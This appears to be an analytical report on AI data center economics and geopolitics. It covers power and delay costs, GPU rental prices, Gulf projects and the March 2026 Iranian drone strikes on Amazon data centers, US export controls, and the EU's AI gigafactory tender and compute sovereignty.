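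Newkirk and colleagues' estimate of the loss from delay, scaled to 100 MW, is about $1.6 billion a year, three times the $543 million in the other model. They assume the chips are already available, so a year without power loses a full year's rent. In practice, developers usually receive the chips near the end of construction. A company that hasn't bought its chips loses the rent but also postpones paying for them, and it may get better ones by waiting.

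This difference could reverse the result. Newkirk and colleagues calculated that, in the median location, a chip-hour has to be worth $1.61 before solar beats the grid. If a year's delay cost only as much as in the Carnegie Endowment's model, each lost chip-hour would be worth about 80 cents, and the grid would be cheaper in most places. Solar therefore looks best for a company that already has chips with nowhere to plug them in, or one that would lose much more than rent by falling behind its rivals.

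### What happens if chips rent for less

Both models rely on rents from a very tight market. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The solar study's $2.40 is therefore reasonable for late 2026. At the price a year earlier, solar would have beaten the grid in little more than half of the locations.

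The $10 figure in the Carnegie Endowment's model is harder to check. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) supports it, with prices of $9.52 and $10.85 for two chips of the same generation as the GB200. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median advertised price of only $5.45 for the newest chips in November 2026, but that group includes a gaming card that probably lowers the median.

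Large customers pay less than advertised prices. SemiAnalysis explains that companies rent most chips on contracts of six months or more and negotiate the price in private. Under its agreement at Narvik, signed before rents rose, Microsoft pays about $2.80 per chip per hour if the rent of about $1.2 billion a year covers half of the chips planned there. A data center with such a contract would earn far less than the one in the model.

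We can estimate from the model's figures how lower revenue affects the ranking of costs. Since 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to the life cycle value, each 1% drop in revenue lowers that value by about $170 million. A one-year delay costs about 5.4% of the project's value, so the loss in dollars shrinks as that value falls, while the electricity bill stays the same however little the chips earn.

| Revenue | Life cycle value | One-year delay | Doubled electricity price | Hot climate | Hot climate as a delay |
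|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the model | $10 billion | $543 million | $441 million | $60 million | 6 weeks |
| 10% lower | $8.3 billion | $451 million | $441 million | $60 million | 7 weeks |
| 25% lower | $5.8 billion | $312 million | $441 million | $60 million | 10 weeks |
| 50% lower | $1.5 billion | $81 million | $441 million | $60 million | 9 months |

If revenue is about 11% lower, doubling the electricity price costs more than a year's delay. If revenue is halved, it costs more than five times as much as the delay, and a hot climate reduces the project's value by 4% instead of 0.6%. The researchers likewise write that power costs matter more when data centers are less profitable.

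The table somewhat exaggerates the effect because it keeps the price of chips fixed. If rents fell by half, Nvidia would probably have to charge less, and the project would keep more of its value. The delay figures also leave out the advantage of being ahead of competitors.

The Carnegie Endowment is right to prioritize speed in late 2026, while chips are scarce and rents are high. But a developer who starts an average American project now will open it around the end of 2028 and run it until about 2040. Rents may change considerably over that period, since H100 rents moved by almost 40% in half a year. A site with cheap electricity and efficient cooling gives up little if it opens on time and rents stay high, and it can stay profitable at rents that would make a more expensive site lose money.

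## The Gulf: data centers abroad and the strikes of March 2026

In the Carnegie Endowment's model, the UAE's advantage over the United States is worth about $350 million for a 100 MW site, nearly six times the added cost of a hot climate. That advantage depends on peace, but in late February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, and on March 1 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

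### Why build in the desert

Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build and money from their sovereign wealth funds, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). They can also connect projects to the grid quickly. A large site in Northern Virginia may wait seven years for a grid connection, partly because several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments are involved in the decisions. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. The Carnegie Endowment gives this as one reason the country's time to power is 22 months.

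Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the AI company in charge of the country's largest data center project. Gulf investors also put money into AI companies and data centers in other countries, which makes it harder for global companies to break ties with the region, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

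Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Running at full load all year, it would need about 44 TWh, slightly more than the UAE's only nuclear plant produces. Giving one customer priority doesn't add to the electricity supply, so the state would have to build a lot of new generation or leave other customers short.

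### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president attended the launch of a 1 GW data center, the first part of the 5 GW campus. It was the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

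The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, has a budget of $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

Saudi Arabia's project belongs to Humain, a company backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund. Humain said it would receive 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and it aims to have 1.9 GW by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the company was planning more than 6 GW in total and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt,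 6 GW would cost more than $260 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would cover about 1%.

### The conditions on the chips

The agreements didn't include the chips, and American companies still needed a Commerce Department license for every sale of advanced AI chips to either country. The department was slow to grant licenses. In November 2025 it approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100 MW data center in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 a year.

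Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives several reasons for the delay. US officials wanted the UAE to honor its investment pledges first and attached strict security and reporting requirements to the sales. Members of Congress worried about the UAE's ties with China, and G42 reportedly had links to the Chinese company Huawei. The article also notes that the approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. This timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the decision.

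In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for a short list of buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies, still needs a license. The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means.

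The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses that this rule doesn't generally ease chip exports to the UAE, while Just Security criticizes G42's new access as nearly unfettered. Both descriptions fit, because the list is short but includes G42 and the main American companies that would fill the campus.

Just Security's strongest objection concerned China. The old licenses had limited how much Chinese companies could use Emirati data centers remotely, and for G42 those limits disappeared along with the licenses. In November 2026 the department partly closed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule that applies to data centers everywhere. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

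Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the trillions of calculations it does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of those chips, which draw about 1 MW, a tiny fraction of the power of a 5 GW campus. The July rule left controls of this type in force for approved buyers, so the limit should also apply to G42.

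### What is running

Little of the planned capacity is running yet. In December 2026 G42's data center company, Khazna, finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus, 4% of the planned 5 GW, and began preparing them for operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman.

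In Saudi Arabia, Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some government services reportedly use them. The UAE had a data center industry, including Amazon's sites, before the AI boom, with 35 to 58 sites in operation according to industry figures quoted by DW.

### March 1, 2026

Drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

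The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment. They also set off the fire suppression systems, and the water damaged more hardware. Diesel generators can keep a data center running when the grid fails, but they are of little use when the building's own power equipment is damaged or the servers are wet.

Two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, customers lost access to virtual servers, file storage and several database services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the damage also disrupted banks, payment systems, ride-hailing apps and food delivery.

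Losing two zones is much worse than losing one. Many cloud databases keep a copy in each of three zones and need two of them to confirm a change. They keep working if one zone fails, but if two fail, the third can't confirm changes even if its machines are undamaged. Amazon also keeps the zones close together, which puts every copy within reach of the same attack.

Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Its services in the region were still disrupted in September, more than six months later. By comparison, the software failure in Virginia in October 2025 lasted less than 15 hours.

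Amazon declined to comment on the damage beyond the updates on its website, according to Egypt Independent (2026), so there is little public evidence of how individual customers recovered. Customers' options depended on where they kept their data. A company with a recent copy in Europe could restart there, with a delay of more than 100 milliseconds for each round trip to the Gulf. A company whose only backup was in Bahrain had copies in two countries, but both were under attack. A bank or ministry that had to keep its records inside the UAE could use only the remaining zone or another local provider.

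Official accounts may also understate the damage. DW cites evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

### Iran's reasons and later threats

Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Its state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS, Amazon's cloud service, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. That doesn't show that the Bahrain site did any military work, and the US military hasn't disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

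Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran has also given a broader justification, U.S. support for the Gulf's AI industry. Later in March, the Revolutionary Guards declared that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets. The list included Microsoft, Oracle, Intel and Cisco, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press. By that logic, a data center becomes a target because of who owns or supplies it, whatever its customers use it for.

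In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain.

By September the UAE was revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would go ahead with added protection, but the rest of the 5 GW would probably be spread across several sites in the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. The most sensitive data, such as military records, could be stored inside mountains in the north and northeast. G42 said work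 was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's specifics.

Underground halls would protect the chips, which are the most expensive part of a data center. But the large coolers that remove their heat must stay outdoors, along with the transformers and power lines. An attacker can shut down the chips by destroying that outdoor equipment.

### What the war does to the economics

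The Carnegie Endowment reran its model for a short and a long war. In both scenarios, it assumed longer construction, higher building costs from shipping problems, and war insurance that the owner pays for every year. The insurance bills in the table are for a 100 MW site costing $4.4 billion, a figure based on Epoch AI's estimate.

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | none | 6 months | 12 months |
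| Extra construction cost, without chips and servers | none | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | none | 0.5% | 1% |
| Yearly insurance bill | none | $22 million | $44 million |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The short war reduces the site's value by about $520 million and the long war by about $1.1 billion, which would put the UAE in sixth place. A six-month delay costs an American site $353 million in the model, so delay accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss in the short war. It accounts for about half in the long war. The rest comes from insurance and higher construction costs.

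Actual insurance prices have been much higher than the model assumes. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate that the cost of $100 million of war coverage in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. At that 5% rate, fully insuring the $4.4 billion site would cost $220 million a year. Twelve years of those premiums, discounted at the model's 6%, would come to about $1.8 billion, or about 40% of the site's value. Prices are unlikely to stay at a wartime peak for that long. But insurers also reduced how much they would cover, and an owner who couldn't buy full insurance would have to bear some of the risk itself, which is easier for a wealthy state than for a private developer.

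The model also leaves out the cost of air defenses and underground halls, and the difficulty of hiring. Only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied there, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites, so the country depends on foreigners who can leave.

So far, progress on the first phase looks closer to what would be expected in a short war than in a long one. Khazna finished the first buildings about 19 months after the launch, although the first 200 MW may miss the 2026 target. The later phases are less certain, because Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect their cost or schedule.

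The Middle East Institute argues that the attacks failed to frighten investors, and that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together still plan 8 to 10 GW. But these plans are weak evidence of investor confidence, since a government can keep a target without spending money on it. The Washington Post reports that OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and that the Abu Dhabi campus is said to have stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

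### Four risks of building abroad

Brookings published its paper in August 2026, the first in a series on the risks American companies take when they put advanced AI data centers abroad. The paper doesn't estimate how likely each risk is. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds such data centers, partly funded it.

The paper's first concern is that spies, criminals or employees could steal chips, software or model weights. Weights are easier to take than chips, which are bulky and leave an empty slot when they go missing. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a single large drive, and copying them leaves the original in place. Restricting foreign sites to inference doesn't remove this danger, because a data center also needs the weights to answer requests.

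Brookings also warns that the host country's laws may let its government demand data or change how a site operates. Even close allies' laws don't always match American interests.

Its third worry is long-term dependency. If many American AI companies relied on the Gulf, its governments could use that as leverage in a dispute, and moving the machines would be slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment compares this leverage to the power of oil exporters and thinks that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm if a government could credibly take it offline. For now, the UAE has more reason to worry, because it needs American chips. G42's approval to buy them without a license runs out in April.

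The last risk is physical attack, which an agreement with the host country can't rule out. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defenses would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. The damage in March supports this view.

### Does spreading sites make them safer?

A country with all its compute in one place can lose all of it in a single attack or disaster. The Carnegie Endowment argues that a coalition of democracies that pooled its geography and power supplies would be more resilient than any one country. The benefit of spreading data centers across countries depends on where the new ones are built.

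Suppose a company needs 1,000 MW. Each site has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed if it is in a safe country and a 10% chance if it is in a dangerous one. These numbers are invented, and the table is calculated as if attacks on different sites were independent.

| Where the 1,000 MW is | Chance of losing any of it | Chance of losing all of it | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site in a safe country | 1% | 1% | 10 MW |
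| 800 MW in a safe country, 200 MW in a dangerous one | 10.9% | 0.1% | 28 MW |
| 200 MW in each of five safe countries | 4.9% | almost zero | 10 MW |

Adding the dangerous site makes a total loss ten times less likely, but it nearly triples the average loss. Spreading capacity across five safe countries protects better against a total loss without raising the average loss. A Gulf site therefore makes sense for resilience only if a company can't find enough power in safer places.

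The assumption of independence is also too optimistic for sites in the same region. On March 1, one wave of attacks damaged data centers in two countries. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus among several Emirati sites would force Iran to use more drones, but the sites would all still be within range. Each site would also need its own air defenses and grid connection.

Spreading sites across countries raises two of the other three risks and lowers the third. Every additional site that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and every additional country brings another set of laws. Dependency falls, because no single host country can cut off most of the capacity. A company could limit the risk of theft by keeping its most valuable models at home and running weaker ones abroad, but then the foreign sites couldn't replace the ones at home in an emergency.

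Brookings concludes that the useful question is which work can go to which country, and on what terms. The strongest case for building in the Gulf is probably inference for nearby users. Mumbai is about 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi and several times farther from Virginia. The campus's backers claim it could serve nearly half the world's population with little delay. Training gains nothing from being close to users, so a developer has less reason to put a training cluster within range of Iranian missiles unless power is much easier to get there.

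Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, argues against moving the region's AI work to safer places. Gulf investors seem to want data centers both at home and abroad. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, recently increased its investment in a data center near Paris that will serve the French AI company Mistral. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that investors and analysts expected businesses to store data in more locations, and Europe to be among the regions that benefit.

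## Europe's AI gigafactories: whether local data centers give local control

American companies that build data centers in the Gulf risk becoming dependent on their host country. European governments have the reverse problem, because their ministries, hospitals and companies rely on cloud services that American companies run. The European Commission wants to reduce that reliance by supporting up to seven very large AI data centers, which it calls AI gigafactories. The goal is compute sovereignty, a state's ability to secure and govern the computing capacity it depends on. Building the data centers in Europe gives Europe some of that control, but how much depends on who runs them and who supplies the chips, software and models.

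### Seven sites and €30 billion

The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and that June received 76 expressions of interest, which didn't commit anyone to build. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts this with OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which received its first chips the same month and was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, at one point planned to publish the formal call for bids in "February 2026 or later", but bidding didn't open until July 30, 2026.

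EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe two sizes of site. The chip numbers are minimums, in H100 equivalents:

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Most the EU will pay in total | €500 million | €1 billion |

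The participating countries must at least match the EU's money. That brings public funding for all seven sites to about €10 billion, and the Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Only the first €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is firm, and the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

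The public money pays for computing time, which the EU and the participating countries promise to buy at an agreed price over a period such as five years. The companies raise the money to build. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion. A €5 billion site could receive at most €850 million from the EU, even if it spent everything on computing equipment, and a large site would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

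These sites are large for Europe but small for the world. JUPITER in Germany, the EU's most powerful existing AI machine, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents, and Stan reports that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI compute. Their minimum capacities add up to 220,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 after expansion. The expanded total is about 4% of the 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. If the world's AI compute keeps doubling every nine months, it will be about ten times its January 2026 level by mid-2028, when the first phase should open, and that phase's 220,000 would be about 0.15% of the total.

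Bids were first due on November 12, 2026. In October the EU moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders rarely submit weeks early. In November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites again, to February 4, 2027, to give governments time to finish their budgets. Bidding for the large sites closed on December 3.

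EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start running within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). That would be faster than the average American project, which the Carnegie Endowment estimates takes 24 months. At the 42 months it estimates for Germany, a site chosen in early 2027 would open in the second half of 2030.

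### Who will rent the machines

Public purchases cover only part of a site's capacity, so bidders have to find other customers. Even Deutsche Telekom, whose AI data center in Munich is sold out and being expanded to 20 MW, has objected to the gigafactory terms. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, criticized them in November, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*. He had expected public customers to fill 30–35% of a site, but said the real share would be 10–15% at most because the figure applies only to the computing equipment. He also said that operators would have to keep 60% of capacity available for the public sector and pay for it while it stood idle. His investors could not finance that, and the company has not decided whether to build.

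A likely bidder has an obvious reason to complain about the terms while the contest is open. But his worry resembles the trouble in western China, where officials found it easier to build data centers than to fill them. Other companies are going ahead. Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage maker Skeleton have teamed up on a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan (2026), *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

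### What a host can do and what a distant customer can lose

The Carnegie Endowment makes a case for having data centers at home. A government can tax a data center on its soil, inspect it, set rules on where data may go and require the operator to work with local partners. A company that has spent billions on a building can't easily leave, so it has more reason to negotiate than one that serves the country from another continent. If AI moves income from workers to companies, a country with no data centers or AI companies may also lose tax revenue with nothing to replace it.

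A customer of foreign data centers has less protection, because the owner's government can impose sanctions or export controls, and the owner can raise prices or give scarce capacity to someone else. Computing also can't be stored for an emergency the way oil can. The Carnegie Endowment considers this risk most serious for armed forces and intelligence agencies, which could lose access during a crisis.

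Suppliers have already cut customers off from ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. An Indian company in India had lost its email because an American supplier was following European law. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, but Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court.

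Both cases involved office software and a single organization, so they don't show how likely a government is to cut off a whole country's AI compute. The American remote access rule of November 2026 is a closer precedent, since it limits access to computing for companies based in China. European customers are in countries allied with the United States and face no such rule, but the rule shows that Washington is willing to control the use of computing capacity as well as the sale of chips.

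### A coalition of democracies

The Carnegie Endowment proposes that the United States and other democracies share the buildout through a loose network, rather than each country building everything itself. They wouldn't need a formal organization or agreement on every question of AI policy. Members would approve one another's projects faster, jointly invest in critical minerals and research AI safety, and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Each company would keep control of its own models, unlike in plans for jointly run AI development.

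The case for spreading data centers across partner countries rests on what each can add. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has cool weather and renewable electricity, and Australia has sunshine. The United States generates less electricity than China, but the United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone, well above China's total. Spreading sites might also soften local opposition, because no single population would carry the whole burden.

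However, a coalition's total electricity generation is a poor guide to how many data centers it could connect. Germany generates plenty of power, but some developers there wait seven years for a connection. Norway and Sweden, two of the coalition's most attractive members, paused large new connections after the study came out.

The coalition would reduce European countries' reliance on Gulf monarchies and on China, but it would do little to protect them from decisions made in Washington, since the plan assumes American leadership, capital and technology. The Carnegie Endowment calls allied worries about American reliability understandable but considers the United States indispensable in AI. France has already hedged by planning a data center venture worth more than $30 billion with the UAE.

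### Territory and nationality

A data center can fall under the laws of more than one country. Among other grounds, international law allows a state to claim authority over what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and over what its citizens and companies do anywhere (the nationality principle). If Microsoft runs a data center in Frankfurt, Germany has authority because the building is there, and the United States has authority because Microsoft is an American company.

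The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to comply with valid orders from US courts or investigators for data they possess or control, even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed the law after Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails it kept in Ireland. EU data protection law restricts such transfers, so an American operator in Frankfurt could receive an order from a US court that European law forbids it to obey.

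The CLOUD Act allows investigators to obtain data but doesn't allow them to shut down a data center. A shutdown would more likely result from sanctions or export controls, which also bind American companies abroad. Customers can limit what a provider hands over by encrypting stored files and keeping the keys. Encryption helps less with AI, because chips normally have to work on decrypted data.

Legal authority also differs from actual control. In a direct conflict, German police could enter the building and a German court could order the local staff to keep the machines running, but American courts could fine the parent company and threaten its much larger business at home. The staff in Frankfurt might not be able to keep the service going if the company's engineers in the United States withdrew the software that manages it.

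### Who runs 775 data centers outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, measured how often American law could reach foreign data centers through their operators. In 2024 they looked for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, mainly using Perplexity, an AI search tool. After checking the sources by hand, they found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

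| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company or body elsewhere | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

The researchers weighted projects by investment because a plain count ignores their size. Suppose a country has nine local data centers worth $10 million each and one American campus worth $1 billion. American companies run 10% of the projects but 92% of the value, and their share of the value is a better guide to who has the computing power. In the researchers' data, the American share of investment was higher among projects that reportedly involve AI, at 56%, than among all projects.

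The largest gap in the data is the 36% of value with no known operator. Depending on how much of it is American, the American share in this sample is between 48% and 84%. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. The sample itself may also be skewed. Many projects had no published cost, and large American companies often announce what they plan to spend, which probably raises their share. Information about China was scarce, and because the search was for "sovereign" projects, it may have missed ordinary commercial sites. It also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the largest projects.

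Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's compute is in the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

By this estimate, American law could reach about three quarters of the world's compute, either because it is in the United States or because an American company owns it. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, whose owners are mostly large American companies, so the calculation mixes two samples. It also includes planned projects that may never open. The rough share is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

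A country that builds a data center and hires Amazon or Microsoft to run it gains taxes, jobs and a territorial claim over the site, but the United States keeps a claim too. The researchers don't conclude that governments should always avoid foreign operators. Some countries may prefer a working American-run site to a local project that never opens. In their data, 12% of projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers.

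### What the gigafactory rules cover

The EU designed its tender to address this problem. Each site must have a coordinator, a lead company or public body that is registered in the EU and controlled by EU governments or citizens. Control can come from veto rights or financial ties as well as majority ownership, so an American company couldn't meet the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Dublin. Staff of the coordinator or the European company hosting the site must do the critical work inside the EU. Operating data must also stay in the EU, and bidders must show that foreign laws can't give anyone unauthorized access.

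The rules are looser for large customers. Global cloud companies may rent part of a gigafactory, run it themselves and sell services from it. Those services may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen their users. If Microsoft rented half of a site, American authorities could still use a warrant to obtain data that Microsoft held there. A European hospital that rented directly from the operator would have much better protection.

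*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy group Open Future, argues that the companies with enough demand to make the gigafactories profitable will probably include the same American firms whose dominance the plan is meant to reduce. EuroHPC JU requires bidders to plan how they will bring in more European customers over time, but an operator that needs income to repay its loans may find it hard to replace a customer that uses half its capacity.

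The chips will also be mostly American at first. American companies designed the processors in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found that information. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make deliveries more predictable, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. Under the tender, the EU only encourages European chips in the second phase. It expects a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of a site opening, or about 2032 for one that opens in mid-2028.

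Local operation still changes what happens in a dispute:

| What a foreign government or company withdraws | Customer of an American cloud | Customer of a European-run gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Loses access at once | Keeps working |
| Sale of new chips to Europe | Keeps working if the cloud stays open to Europeans | Keeps working, but the site falls behind |
| Updates to the site's software | Keeps working if the cloud stays open to Europeans | Keeps working, with growing security problems |
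| Access to an American AI model | Loses the model | Loses it, unless the site may keep and run the weights |

A gigafactory therefore turns some sudden cutoffs into gradual declines, which could still be steep. If a site received no new chips for three years while the world's compute doubled every nine months, its share of the total would fall to a sixteenth of what it had been.

Models are the weakest point in local control. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a model on local machines falls behind without continued access to its developer. If a ministry uses a closed American model, the developer can withdraw it even if the chips are in Europe. The ministry would then have to switch to a European model or one with public weights, which it could at least run on local machines.

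### Finland, Cyprus and the cost of spreading out

Silicon Continent's 2025 essay *Should everyone get an AI industry?* criticizes the way Europe distributes these projects. Data centers benefit from being near one another, as in Northern Virginia, and the EU could put them where power and permits are easiest to get. Businesses pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in Finland and 25 cents in Cyprus. The essay predicted that the EU would scatter its sites anyway. Its claim that 12 countries had already received gigafactories is wrong, since the EU has not yet chosen any, but EuroHPC JU does expect the seven sites to be in at least seven countries.

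The price gap is large enough to matter even for AI, where electricity is usually a small part of the cost. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 131 MW, or 1.15 TWh a year at full load. That electricity would cost about €195 million a year more in Cyprus than in Finland. In just over five years, the difference would exceed the €1 billion that the EU would pay toward a large site. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so the real gap would be smaller, and nobody has proposed a large site in Cyprus. Electricity costs in Germany or Italy would fall between the two.

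Silicon Continent argues that governments accept the higher cost because the gains from a cluster are hard to share across the EU, so a country that wants some of them has to host a site itself. In the United States, Loudoun County, Virginia, collects about ten dollars in tax for every dollar it spends on services for data centers. Other states benefit indirectly, because successful companies pay federal taxes that Washington spends across the country. The EU's budget, however, is only about 1% of its economic output. If a cluster added €100 million a year to Finland's economy, roughly €1 million would reach the common budget, to be divided among 27 countries.

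The funding rules support this explanation. According to EuroHPC JU, a country that promised money owes nothing if the EU doesn't choose a site there, though it may choose to support a site in another country. So governments are mostly offering to pay for machines on their own territory. Without the promise of local machines, the EU might have cheaper sites but less money to build them.

The sovereignty argument doesn't require a site in every country. A Cypriot ministry worried about an American cutoff would be about as safe using a European-run data center in Finland as one at home, unless it also worried that Finland might cut off access. Silicon Continent questions whether national security is a real concern between EU members. Having several sites does protect against a local grid failure or attack, but the EU could get that protection from three or four well-chosen places. The pauses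 in Norway and Sweden show that there are also limits to how much capacity can be concentrated in one place.

### What dependence costs

Comparisons of data center sites, including the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, cover electricity, construction, taxes and delay. They leave out the harm from losing access to foreign compute, because that harm occurs only if access is cut off. Supporters of European sites can reasonably argue that a more expensive data center may be worth building as insurance against that loss.

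The value of that insurance depends on the extra yearly cost of European capacity, the damage it would prevent in a cutoff and the chance of a cutoff in a given year. In an invented example, European sites cost an extra €200 million a year and a cutoff would do €20 billion of damage. Sites that could prevent all of that damage would be worth the money if the yearly chance of a cutoff was above 1%. If they could replace only a tenth of the lost service, they would prevent €2 billion of damage, and the chance would have to be above 10%. Size therefore matters as much as location, because a few small sites might keep hospitals and ministries running but could not replace the American cloud for the whole economy.

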